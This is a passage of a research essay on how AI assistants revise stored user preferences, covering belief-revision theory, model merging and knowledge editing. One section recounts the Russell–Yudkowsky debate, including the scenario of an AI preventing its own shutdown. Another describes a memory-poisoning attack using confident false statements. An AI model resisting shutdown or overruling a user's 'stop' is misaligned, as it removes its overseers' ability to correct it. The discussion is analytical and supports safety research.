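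Dilution is a serious problem even without conflicts. In Lin and Kang's experiments with a small vision model, models fine-tuned separately for 20 image tasks had an average accuracy of 89.8%. Averaging the weights of all 20 gave a single model with 61.1% accuracy, only a little above the base model's 55.6% before fine-tuning.

### Models trained on different preferences

Preferences are closer to corrections than image tasks are, and two methods from 2023 merged models trained on them. In rewarded soups, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model for each of several rewards, such as different measures of what makes a good answer. They then mixed the weights:

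θ = μ₁θ₁ + μ₂θ₂ + … + μₙθₙ, where the μᵢ add up to 1

Changing the proportions μ produces a range of compromises between the rewards without further training. In the length example, mixing the "short" and "long" models would give any length from 50 to 300 words. Somebody still has to choose the proportions, and that choice serves the same purpose as the importance ranking that Haret and Wallner's procedure requires.

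With personalised soups, Joel Jang and colleagues came closer to the case of one user with several wishes. They trained six models, one for each preference, in three opposed pairs such as concise against informative. Merging one model from each pair gives eight possible styles. With ten pairs, 20 models would give 1,024 styles. But the design avoids conflict, because it never merges opposed models such as "concise" and "informative".

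Merging has since become a standard tool for this kind of work, and Song and Zheng's (2026) survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, lists safety alignment among its main applications. Jeong and colleagues let a developer specify how important each task is, then learn a separate weight for each direction within the adapters. They found that the directions that matter most change substantially when the priorities change, so scaling whole adapters, as rewarded soups does with whole models, may not be the best way to express a user's priorities. Their method kept 76.3% of the adapters' accuracy on eight image tasks, compared with 68.0% for KnOTS with TIES. Its "preferences" are priorities among tasks such as reading digits and recognising cars, so the result doesn't show how the method would handle two opposed instructions.

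### Training as belief revision

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) connects weight changes to the theory of belief revision for binary neural networks. In these networks, every input is 0 or 1, and the output counts as 0 or 1 depending on a threshold.

Consider a network with two inputs, one for short replies (s) and one for worked steps (w), which outputs 1 if that way of behaving is acceptable. If it outputs 1 only for "s and w" and "w only", its behaviour corresponds to the belief set Cn({w}). Any binary network with one output corresponds to a belief set in this way. Each training step that changes the outputs therefore takes the network from one belief set, Kᵢ, to another, Kᵢ₊₁. Aravanis proves that, under one condition, there are sentences φᵢ and ψᵢ for each step such that

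Kᵢ₊₁ = (Kᵢ ∗ φᵢ) ÷ ψᵢ

The revision is lexicographic, and the contraction is a counterpart called moderate contraction. Each satisfies the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for its kind of change. An earlier theorem by Aravanis needed no condition, but it used full meet revision and contraction, which discard too much.

The condition, called SD, requires that if two stages of training give the same output for an input, every stage between them gives that output too. When outputs are 0 or 1, the output for any input can therefore change at most once during training. Aravanis acknowledges that the condition is "not guaranteed by design" but argues that it often holds in practice.

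The evidence comes from two very small networks. One learned to detect whether at least two of its three inputs were 1, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over four stages. The other learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and classified 29 of its 30 training images correctly. Both met the condition. But in the first network, every stage only ruled out further inputs, so each stage added information consistent with what the network already encoded, and there was no contradiction for revision to resolve.

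The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because the proof constructs φᵢ and ψᵢ from the belief sets before and after each step. If the two sets contradict each other, φᵢ describes the entire new set. The proof assumes nothing about training except that it changes each output at most once, so the theorem would hold for any other process that does the same. It shows that such a history can be described as a series of rational revisions, but not that training on a user's correction produces the revision the correction called for. A network trained on "not short" could wrongly drop worked steps as well and still satisfy the theorem.

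For accumulated corrections, the condition excludes the most important cases. A user who asks for short replies, then long ones, then short ones again wants some outputs to change and change back, which SD forbids. The theorem is also hard to apply to large language models, because they produce text instead of a single yes or no, and nobody can list their behaviour on all inputs to find out which belief set it represents. Finally, the theorem describes successive steps in the training of one network, so it does not cover adding together two adapters that learned their corrections separately.

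## Should the latest correction always win?

AGM and the operators for long sequences satisfy the Success postulate, so they always accept the newest correction. Non-prioritised revision and systems that weigh corrections as evidence can reject it.

One reason to keep Success is that it leaves the user in charge. If she says "stop citing statutes", the assistant stops citing them. Under weighing, the same message may have no effect because of a history she has probably forgotten, and she may not repeat it. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents take part in deliberations on their users' behalf. Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of its hosted agents, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have had nothing to fix, but if people correct their assistants this rarely, a system that requires a correction to be repeated may never receive the repeat.

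Old preferences also tend to persist even when no rule favours them. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for resources on Indian classical music theory. The agent finds suitable ones but still links them to her old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. A firm rule that the newest request wins would at least counteract this tendency.

### Messages that only look like corrections

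The usual objection to Success is that people say things they don't want an assistant to obey forever. Besides making the slips that weighing is meant to catch, a user may joke that all replies should be haiku from now on, or write "just the number" while running for a train. A system that stores all of these as standing rules will serve the user badly.

A recorded preference may not even be the user's own. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant suggests choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user doesn't answer and asks when her passport expires, but the memory system records the suggestion as her choice. When she later asks for another audiobook, all four agents in the test follow the recorded preference without checking, and one explains that it is acting "per your preference".

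However, Success only covers what to do with an input, not which messages count as inputs. A system can therefore filter messages first and still obey every correction that passes. *MindMemOS* (2026) doesn't store corrections in lasting memory if they matter only to the current task. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) marks incoming information as accepted, pending or rejected, so a system can store the remark about haiku without acting on it.

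Filtering estimates what the user meant by a message, while weighing can overrule a message even when its meaning is clear. But if a filter wrongly classifies "just the answer" as a passing remark, the user's correction has no effect, just as if it had been outweighed.

### A wrong record or a changed user

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that no single set of postulates suits every application. Update, which changes a record because the world has changed, needs different postulates from revision, which adds new information about an unchanged world.

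The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone tells you there is a book on the table, you conclude that there is no magazine. If they instead tell you that someone has since put a book there, you can't rule out the magazine, because it may already have been there.

The same can happen with corrections. Suppose an assistant knows from an incomplete note only that a user wants either a table or a chart in her monthly report. She then writes, "Put a table in the monthly report." She may be clarifying what she always wanted, which calls for revision, or her new manager may have started asking for tables, which calls for update.

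| What she may have wanted before | After revision | After update |
|---|---|---|
| table only | table only | table only |
| chart only | ruled out | table and chart |

Revision treats the message as a clue to which of the two old possibilities was right, so the report gets a table and no chart. Update takes each old possibility separately and changes it as little as the message requires. If she used to want a chart, the manager's request is no sign that she has stopped wanting one. In symbols, with ⋄ for update and w for each way of behaving that fits the record,

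K⋄p = ⋂ (w⋄p)

so the system accepts only what holds after every one of these separate changes. Here that is "table", with the chart left open.

The newest message wins under both AGM revision and update. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) lists the postulates for each, and both lists include Success, which requires the system to accept the new information. They differ on Vacuity. A request for a table is compatible with the record, so AGM requires the system to keep the whole record, including "not both". Update guarantees that the record stays the same only if the record already implied the request.

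The difference between revision and update is also smaller than people usually suppose. Bonanno agrees with an earlier finding by Peppas and colleagues that the two are much the same for a fixed belief set K. If the record settles every question, the strong form of update in Bonanno's comparison satisfies all the AGM postulates. The two differ when the record leaves something open, as real records nearly always do. They also differ when the record contradicts itself. Revision by a consistent message restores consistency but update does not, so a system that treated every correction as a change of mind could never repair a contradictory memory.

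Dates make the choice easier to handle. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to each sentence. For the user who asked for formality in January and said "stop being so formal" in June, the new wish dates from June if she has changed, or from January if the assistant had misunderstood her. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* makes the related point that revision doesn't need a static world, only statements whose truth doesn't change over time. "She wanted formal letters in January" is such a statement because its truth doesn't depend on what she wants now.

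But somebody still has to choose the date, and the message may not contain it. In *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates*, a reasoner believes that a bird has a broken wing, then learns that it doesn't. The wing may have healed or may never have been broken, and the new evidence alone can't generally show which. *Habermolt* reports the same problem with its users' revisions, and suggests asking users, when they make a revision, whether the agent got something wrong or their view has changed. The answer would matter because the platform applies corrections only to future contributions, which is fine after a change of mind but leaves past misrepresentations in place.

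### When weighing beats the latest message

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory system called Nous, which he built to keep a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as a person's employer, and update it by Bayes' rule. When he replaced this update with "last write wins", which puts all the probability on the newest value, the system did just as well on 385 questions from three LoCoMo conversations. A language model judged 72.5% of the answers correct with last write wins and 69.6% with Bayesian updating. Word overlap with the right answers was 36.3 with last write wins and 36.8 with Bayesian updating.

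Singh's explanation is that the Bayesian system gave every statement the same reliability, and that LoCoMo rarely contains unreliable statements that contradict reliable ones. So he had a language model estimate reliability from phrasing. Hedges like "I think" lowered the score and words like "confirmed" raised it. He tested this on 60 invented scenarios in which a value changes over time and some statements are false. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the current value:

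| Type of scenario | Last write wins | Most frequent value | Language model reading all statements | Bayesian with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, some noise | 42 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Reliable and unreliable statements conflict | 25 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Value changes once, clearly | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Value has only just changed | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| False statements sound confident | 42 | 50 | 17 | 0 |

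Last-write-wins is perfect when the value has really changed but does poorly when a later statement is wrong. The Bayesian system handles both cases, but only because Singh wrote the first four types so that confident statements are true. He reversed this in the last type, and the system got everything wrong.

Hedged wording is an unreliable sign of how sure a user is about a correction. Someone who says "I think the meeting is on Tuesday" is unsure about the day, but someone who says "maybe keep these a bit shorter?" may be quite sure and just being polite. A system that treated politeness as doubt would give too little weight to corrections from its most polite users.

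### Other people's words

Singh also tested an attack in which someone feeds false statements into memory to overwrite a value that four trusted statements support. Confident phrasing fooled the reliability estimate, which averaged 0.96 for authoritative lies. He therefore capped each statement's reliability by its source:

r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

When the attacker could use only a source with a trust of 0.2, one false statement defeated last-write-wins in all 400 trials. A majority vote over statements withstood three false statements but failed against ten, while the capped system withstood fifty.

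This last result follows from arithmetic. If there are only two possible values, a statement with reliability r multiplies the odds of what it asserts by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.2 the factor is 1/4, so repeating a lie makes it less likely to be believed. A source with reliability below 0.5 can therefore never make a claim more likely by repeating it, and Singh found that the protection did fail above about 0.55. The same arithmetic also discounts true corrections from honest people with low trust scores. When Singh sent true corrections through a source with trust 0.3, accuracy on the contradiction scenarios fell from 100% to 54%.

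The attack is a good argument for tracking who said what, but a weaker one against letting a user's latest correction win. When Singh gave the attacker's source the same trust as the others, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection came from knowing the source, not from the weighing. A system that let the newest message win only among the user's own messages would have blocked this attack too. Neither approach is enough if the system loses track of the source. When the false statements passed through a trusted tool, they took on its higher trust, and the attack succeeded again. Preventing that requires tracing every statement to its origin, which Singh simulated but did not build into the system.

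### How much one complaint should change

Even if the latest correction wins, it may be unclear how much else should change. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for facts that have gone out of date without anyone saying so. For example, a user complains about an answer that relied on her old city. Perhaps only the city has changed, or perhaps she has moved and her commute has changed too. Her complaint doesn't include the new values.

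To estimate whether memory helped, their system compares each answer with one produced without memory. One rule uses only the latest result for the fact in question. A second rule adds up the last 32 results across all facts. When the rules disagree, the system follows the first unless the second would have done better over the last eight results.

Kang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B-A3B on streams of questions. With both models, the single-fact adviser did better on one stream and the all-facts adviser did better on another. Where the advisers disagreed, the combined system was right 83% to 87% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for the better adviser. Over whole streams, its lead was only about two percentage points. The researchers also removed dates from the text and delayed corrections to the memory. When the memory was refreshed after a single pass through the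 facts, trusting it was enough and gave 93% accuracy. This supports using the plain rule when the user states the new value and the system records it promptly, since a cleverer method can then add little.

A rule that the latest correction wins still doesn't settle what else that correction should change. The user who left her law firm, for example, may or may not still want statutes cited.

### Keeping up without being pushed around

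In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) report that models that follow users' real changes of mind are worse at ignoring apparent ones. They built 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 conversations each, about health, politics, personal values and products. The user sometimes meets new evidence and changes her view, but her view should stay roughly the same when the conversation pushes in some direction without new evidence. The models had to state the user's current views as numbers.

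The models tested are old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, LLaMA-3 70B and 8B, and Mistral-Large. With access to earlier conversations, GPT-4o scored highest on following real changes (0.83) but only 0.61 on resisting drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 on following real changes and 0.81 on resisting drift.

This trade-off may be partly an artefact of the scoring. The score for resisting drift is 1 minus the similarity between the model's change and the user's actual change. If the user's views didn't change, the similarity is zero and every model gets a perfect score. If they changed slightly, a model that follows the change accurately scores worse than one that changes at random.

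Another measure in the study avoids the problem by taking how often a model changes its estimate after new evidence and subtracting how often it does so without any. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.42, so all three distinguished the two situations to some extent. A system therefore may not have to choose between responding to new evidence and keeping its estimates stable without it.

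### When to ask

Some conflicts can't be resolved from what is in memory, and Yang and colleagues built 541 test cases of this kind. In 227 of them, sources disagree, such as a written insurance policy and a verbal exception to it. Others involve preferences that depend on context or habits that come and go. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received all the relevant memories. Two other models graded their answers from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities, and none of the five models tested reached an average of 15 out of 20.

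The models usually noticed the conflict, but they were worst at asking the question that would resolve it. For habits that come and go, they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for reporting the memories faithfully and about 0.7 for asking that question. They would recount how a user had started and abandoned an exercise routine several times, then recommend a routine as if she would stick to it.

Yang and colleagues also tried fixed rules. Always following the latest memory committed the assistant to one answer in every case of an on-and-off habit. Following the majority did no better on context-dependent preferences, since 28% of those cases were ties. Always asking gave the user no help until she replied. Because the grading rewards caution, any rule that simply picks a winner was bound to lose points, and Yang and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a general ranking. In their own method,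 the model first writes down what is uncertain, then decides whether to commit, answer conditionally, ask, verify, wait, or try something reversible. All three models they tested matched their confidence to the evidence better with this method, though Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less of what mattered and gained little overall.

Asking is worthwhile when the answer would change what the assistant does and a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption. Suppose a booking needs a non-refundable deposit of $95, and the user would pay $2 to avoid a question. The assistant should ask if there is more than about a 2% chance that she doesn't want the booking. If the assistant is unsure whether a paragraph would be too long, it can just write it, because her reaction will show whether it was. Asking about a standing rule is more useful than asking about a single reply, since one answer may settle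 hundreds of later cases.

An assistant can only ask about a conflict that its memory has preserved, so it can't ask if the new correction has overwritten the old one. Yang and colleagues had four memory systems extract memories from conversations. Letta kept the complete conflict in 92% of cases, while MemOS did so in 46%.

*Operative Contexts* distinguishes what an agent has stored from what guides its behaviour, and proposes that agents work out, before acting, which conflicts to show the user. Otherwise an agent may act on outdated or misapplied information without her knowing. Showing her conflicts is compatible with Success. After "stop being so formal", the assistant could reply, "I'll write informally from now on, including to clients. In January you asked for formal client letters." The latest correction wins, and she can undo it at once if the assistant applied it too broadly. The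 paper proposes tests for such behaviour, and a second version of its abstract adds that memory should remain "contestable". Too many notices would train people to ignore them, so the assistant has to judge which conflicts matter.

### Corrections a system might refuse

A system that overrules its user's latest correction is only annoying when the correction is about reply length, but the same reasoning becomes dangerous if the correction is "stop". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts a dispute about this between Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

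Russell's approach gives an AI the goal of satisfying human preferences without telling it what they are. The AI treats everything people do as evidence of those preferences, including attempts to switch it off. Suppose it can act, switch itself off, or announce the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Russell argues that it will announce the action unless it is already certain what the human would decide, so its uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction.

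Yudkowsky replies that this reason stops applying once more evidence isn't worth collecting, even if the AI is still uncertain. An AI could foresee that point and prevent people from switching it off beforehand, then learn everything it can about their preferences and act on its conclusions. If its way of learning preferences was wrong from the start, nobody could then fix it. Russell objects that an AI could become sure of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out the truth beforehand. Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that people can't correct.

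A memory system that weighs corrections has a mild version of the same problem if it treats preferences as fixed. Allowing for changes of mind helps only if the correct interpretation is among the possibilities the system represents. For example, if it has stored a request for privacy as a preference about writing style, reweighing the corrections will not fix the mistake.

A designer can limit the danger by letting some corrections, such as "stop", "ask me first" and "forget that", take effect immediately without being weighed. A message that gives the assistant more freedom could need stronger evidence. Ignoring a restriction by mistake may do permanent damage, whereas obeying one unnecessarily usually causes only some delay. There are exceptions, such as "stop reminding me about my medication", where obeying could do serious harm.

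Always obeying the latest correction causes problems too. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagines a valet helping an ageing billionaire write a will. The billionaire is losing his faculties and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he misremembers what he was like then. The valet could serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he now imagines he was. If the latest correction always wins, the valet must serve the man as he is, and nobody can bind their later self. A user who says "don't let me email my boss after midnight, whatever I say then" wants a rule that her next message can't override, but Success doesn't allow one.

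In the comments on Armstrong's essay, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Wei Dai discuss which version of the user an AI should answer to. Christiano chooses the current one. Dai points out that an AI can influence what the current user wants, even by honest argument, so what she approves of can change. Christiano accepts this, and says the aim is for the AI to influence her values only in ways she wants. Dai worries that small errors could still build up, and that many users have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change. The first step can be as ordinary as in the audiobook case, where the assistant suggested something, the memory recorded it as the user's wish, and later purchases followed it.

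### What would settle it

None of these experiments measured how often users disown a correction they have clearly made, or how often a conflict between two corrections reflects a real change of mind. The choice depends on both. If changes of mind are common and slips are rare, weighing the corrections will nearly always favor the latest one and only make the outcome less predictable, but if slips are common, it could prevent many mistakes. Singh considers a test on real conversations the most urgent next step.

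A convincing trial would follow real users for months and randomly assign each to one of three assistants: one that obeys the latest correction, one that weighs corrections against each other, or one that obeys the latest correction but shows the user what it replaced. Whenever a user reversed an instruction, the assistant would ask whether it had misunderstood her, she had changed her mind, she had meant the instruction only once, or the words weren't hers. The trial would count unwanted actions, repeated corrections and interruptions separately, because one unwanted email can matter more than fifty long replies. It would need many users, because few people on the deliberation platform revised anything.

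A trial can't determine whether a user's earlier corrections should ever overrule her later ones. A designer could let the user decide by marking a few corrections as binding and saying in advance how she can lift them. This would be screened revision with a protected core that she chooses, and the latest correction could still win everywhere else.

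## Can combined weight changes meet the standards of belief revision?

A written record keeps the date of each correction, so the latest can override earlier ones that conflict with it. Addition, averaging and TIES combine adapters without regard to order, and a short proof shows that no method that disregards order can meet the AGM postulates.

Suppose a user gives two contradictory corrections, p and ¬p, and the system trains a separate adapter for each from the same base model. Let K describe the base model's behavior, and let ∗ stand for merging in an adapter.

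1. The merge ignores order, so K∗p∗¬p and K∗¬p∗p are the same state.
2. In K∗p∗¬p the newest correction is ¬p, so Success requires this state to contain ¬p.
3. In K∗¬p∗p the newest correction is p, so Success requires the same state to contain p.
4. A state that contains both p and ¬p violates Consistency.

The proof does not depend on weights, so it still holds with better coordinates or cleverer trimming. It also covers belief merging, which omits Success by design. It requires only two corrections that no single reply can satisfy, not necessarily exact opposites, such as "under 50 words" and "at least 300 words".

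A reply can't be short and long at once, so in practice Success is the postulate that fails. If a user asks for 50 words in one correction and 300 in another, addition violates Success in either order, and TIES violates it if the request for 50 came last.

The Darwiche-Pearl postulate C2, under which a contrary message cancels the one before it, fails for a similar reason. It requires K∗p∗¬p = K∗¬p and K∗¬p∗p = K∗p. If order makes no difference, the two left-hand sides are equal, so K∗¬p and K∗p must be equal too. A system could then satisfy C2 only if opposite requests had the same effect.

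Ignoring order does no harm when corrections are compatible, because AGM also gives the same result in either order when p, q and K are consistent together. It is also correct by Bayesian standards if the user's preference is taken as fixed. Each message that is 90% reliable then shifts the log odds by the same amount, log 9, much as each adapter adds its task vector to the weights. However, a Bayesian system compares the totals and writes replies of whichever length has the higher total, whereas summed weights produce a blend.

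### Ways around the proof

A system could give recent adapters more weight, for example by multiplying all the older ones by some β below 1 whenever a new one arrives. If the default is 150 words and a user asks for 300 and then for 50, the result is 150 + 150β − 100, or 50 + 150β words. If she would accept anything under 100 words, β must be below one third. That would satisfy Success, but it would also shrink every other older correction, including those that nothing contradicted. A request for British spelling that she made five corrections ago would keep less than half a percent of its strength.

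It could also train on the corrections one after another, but the result would then depend on their order. Experiments on repeated edits show that this also gives the designer little control over what else changes.

A third option copies the Levi identity, which withdraws the old commitment before adding the new one. For the user who asked for 50 words and now wants 300, the system subtracts the 50-word adapter, which restores the length to 150 words, and then adds the 300-word adapter. If the adapters were trained separately and combined by plain addition, the subtraction is exact and leaves British spelling unchanged. This option follows AGM more closely than the others, but the weights contain no list of which adapters contradict each other. That list, which must include conflicts among three or more corrections, has to come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is a text record.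 The system would then use the record to resolve conflicts, and the weights would only implement the result.

Finally, a system could keep all adapters separate and choose among them for each request. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, notes that serving separately fine-tuned models means storing a copy of each and routing every input. Adapters take up far less space than whole models. But one reply may have to be short, in British spelling and free of bullet points, so the router would still have to combine several adapters, though it could leave out the ones that conflict.

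### Losses without any contradiction

When a new correction contradicts nothing, Inclusion and Vacuity together require the system to add it and change nothing else. Merging often fails this easier test too. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) took 64 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B from a public collection covering a wide range of tasks. They drew 25 random groups of eight and merged each group by averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. In about two thirds of the groups, the worst-hit task lost more than 30% of its score. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original scores.

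They also fine-tuned eight models, from T5-Base to Qwen2.5-14B, on eight tasks from GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding. They used five methods here, adding DARE and SLERP, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line. Average losses ranged from 13% to 34%, except with DARE, where they reached 66%.

The results depended far more on the task than on the merging method. On WNLI, a yes-or-no task about what a pronoun refers to, Qwen2.5-14B scored 84.5% before merging and between 11% and 20% afterwards with every method tested. Guessing would give about 50%, so the merged models must have answered in the wrong form or been consistently wrong.

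To find out what predicts such losses, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their Qwen2.5-3B models. They tested four measures of conflict between the weights, including the share of weights changed in opposite directions in the two models, which is the problem TIES is designed to fix. None of the four had a statistically significant link with the losses. The researchers also compared the two models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text, on the same inputs. The similarity of these states was significantly linked with the losses for every merging method except DARE.

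For 28 pairs, the reported p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 for hidden states and at most about 0.35 for the weight measures. Hidden states are clearly the better predictor, but 28 pairs are too few to show that conflict between weights is irrelevant. In one group of eight adapters, replacing the least compatible task reduced the worst loss under TIES from 71% to 18% or 19%, depending on the replacement.

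Cao and colleagues explain the collapse with a theorem. Define the distance between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their hidden states, and let Δ be the largest distance between any two of the models being merged. For any merged model, the squared distance to at least one of the originals is then no less than

Δ²/4

This is because no point can be closer than Δ/2 to both of two points that are Δ apart. The theorem also states that some weighted average of the models comes within a squared distance of

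n / (2(n + 1)) · Δ²

of all of them, where n is the number of dimensions of the hidden state. This equals Δ²/4 when n is 1 and approaches Δ²/2 as n grows. The paper's introduction presents the larger value as the limit that no method can beat, but the theorem proves only Δ²/4.

The theorem explains less than it seems to. Its lower limit applies to any model, merged or not. The limit also concerns hidden states rather than accuracy, so a model could differ internally from both originals and still do both tasks well. The guarantee about weighted averages assumes that every mixture of the models keeps a low training loss, an assumption that is hard to reconcile with collapse.

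Merging and revision have different aims. Merging is meant to produce a model close to all the originals, and for two opposed adapters the best compromise is halfway between them. The success postulate of belief revision requires a model that behaves like the newest adapter, however far that is from the old one.

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, explain failed merges differently. They trained 639 adapters, each correcting one factual error of a small Llama model, then repeatedly merged each adapter with random others. Some corrections survived every merge, while others rarely survived. The most robust ones survived equally well whether their partners were robust or fragile, so Rahamim and colleagues conclude that survival depends mainly on the adapter itself. The best predictor of survival was the base model's existing knowledge. A correction tended to last if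 the base model had given the right answer almost as much probability as its wrong one.

The two explanations may be compatible. In the GLUE experiments, the hidden states for WNLI were far from those for nearly every other task, so WNLI might have done badly whatever it was merged with. Neither study merged adapters that contradict each other. When adapters do contradict each other, how well one does must depend on what it is merged with, because the merged model can follow one correction only by violating the other.

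If Rahamim and colleagues are right, merging will preserve corrections that ask for something the model nearly does already and weaken those that ask for something unusual, even though users have more reason to make the unusual ones. In AGM's terms, the base model would supply an entrenchment ordering that neither the user nor the designer chose.

### First come, first served

When a system merges adapters one at a time, order can matter again and the proof no longer applies. Sequential merging may also favour the oldest correction. Xia's method removes from each task vector whatever lies along the main directions of other tasks, then adds up the rest. The joint version removes the directions of all other tasks, but the sequential version removes only those of earlier tasks, so the first task vector stays intact.

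On eight image tasks with the same settings, the joint version averaged 88.03% accuracy and the sequential version 69.64%. The sequential version was accurate on early tasks, with 99.6% on handwritten digits and 93.8% on satellite photographs. Its accuracy on later ones fell to 64.8% for aerial scenes, 51.1% for car models and 36.1% for a large set of everyday scenes. Some of these tasks are harder, but the joint version at its best setting reached 84.3% on the cars and 75.0% on the everyday scenes. The sequential version thus does the reverse of what Success requires, because the earliest task keeps its directions and the newest can use only those that remain.

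The joint version isn't ready to handle user corrections either. It ignores order, and with RoBERTa-large, a language model, it scored only 31.4, compared with 59.7 for task arithmetic. Xia attributes part of that gap to scaling, since task arithmetic without its usual scaling factor scored 39.8.

A method for merging AI agents shows a milder version of the same bias. *BACAM* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) merged four agents one after another, one each for web shopping, using software tools, searching for information and doing simulated household tasks. Across the four orders tested, the final average success rate ranged from 56.0% to 62.8%. The agent that came first lost little. When the shopping agent was first, its success rate fell only from 78.0% alone to 77.2% after the other three were merged in. When it was added later, the merged model immediately scored 10 to 15 percentage points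 below the shopping agent alone.

BACAM learns how far to move each weight towards the new agent's. It brings the model's behaviour on the new task as close as possible to the new agent's, while limiting drift on each earlier task to a fixed amount. AGM reverses these priorities by requiring that the new input be accepted and preserving the old beliefs as far as that allows. The difference hardly matters for shopping and search, because one model can do both. But if a user asked for short replies and later for long ones, BACAM's limit on drift would block the new request. A designer could lift the limit for the old request, but would first have to know which earlier request conflicts with the new one.

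BACAM also has to keep sample inputs and a working environment for every earlier task. The average fell from 62.8% to 44.0% when each round used one trial run per task instead of twenty. Applying BACAM to user corrections would require keeping examples of each old correction and a way to test them.

### Correcting the same fact twice

Model editing changes one fact at a time directly in the weights. The proof doesn't apply to successive edits because they build on each other. Researchers have tested cases in which one edit contradicts another.

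Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, edited two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with four methods. When they changed the same fact twice, in 79% to 100% of cases the newest answer was more probable than the one it replaced, so the edits mostly satisfied Success.

The edited models did worse on the consequences of an edit. In the researchers' example, one edit makes Jacques the husband of Marie, and a later edit makes Maurice the wife of Jacques. Asked whose husband Jacques is, the model might still answer Marie instead of Maurice. When the researchers tested for the newer fact indirectly in such cases, the newer fact prevailed over the old one at most 15% of the time, and never with ROME, a widely used editing method. The edited models violate Closure because they don't reflect what follows from their newest edit.

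The researchers also changed facts and then changed them back. If K already contains p, this should restore K under C2 and Vacuity, since K∗¬p∗p = K∗p = K. They tested this on questions with several right answers, such as the places where someone studied. Changing an answer back usually restored it, but in GPT-J between 57% and 97% of the other right answers were less probable than before the two edits. Including several right answers in the edit reduced this to under 4%, but that requires knowing them in advance.

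Edits can also damage each other even when they don't conflict. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on three models of up to 7 billion parameters. With ROME, MEMIT and PMET, edits worked much less well when they all concerned one subject, and later edits damaged earlier ones. This happened even with compatible facts, such as an athlete's team and his citizenship.

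These three methods treat a table of weights W as a lookup. A key k retrieves a value v, so that

Wk = v

The key depends only on the subject, and the value contains the facts about it. An edit changes W so that the athlete's key retrieves a value with the new team. The edit about citizenship then uses almost the same key and partly overwrites the first edit. The other three methods were little affected by shared subjects, but they were less effective to begin with. Such overwriting could be a serious problem for user corrections, because so many of them have the same subject, the assistant's replies.

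More recent editing methods still have trouble when a new correction contradicts an earlier one. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, taught LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 facts, then a contrary answer for each, then the original facts again. After each round, they gave the model multiple-choice questions that included the answer it had given before any editing. The table shows how often it chose the answer it had just been taught. Before any editing, it chose the correct fact 33.7% of the time.

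| Editing method | After the fact | After the contrary | After the fact again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

Even with AlphaEdit, the model accepted the contrary answer only a little more than half the time, and teaching it the fact again didn't restore the original result. So Success and C2 both measurably fail here.

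RLEdit and UltraEdit barely changed the model's choices in the first round, although the edited models gave the new answer to 72.5% and 58.5% of open questions respectively. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. It is a good reason to test a correction in situations likely to bring back the model's old habit, and not just to check the next reply. Text in the prompt was more effective than any of the three methods. Even the unedited model chose the correct fact 88.5% of the time when the prompt included a passage supporting it.

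### Removing one edit among many

When a user withdraws one correction, the system should remove it and keep the others. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tested a similar task with factual edits. They made 100 edits, then tried to undo 50 of them without the original weights or a list of the other 50. Their method breaks the edited weights into directions ordered by importance, then shrinks the parts of the leading directions that affect the selected facts. Ideally, the model would then give the original model's answers on those facts and the edited model's answers on everything else.

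| Model and editing method | Data set | Selected edits undone | Other edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | CounterFact | 96% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | ZsRE | 95% | 93% |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | CounterFact | 59% | 55% |
| LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | ZsRE | 41% | 49% |

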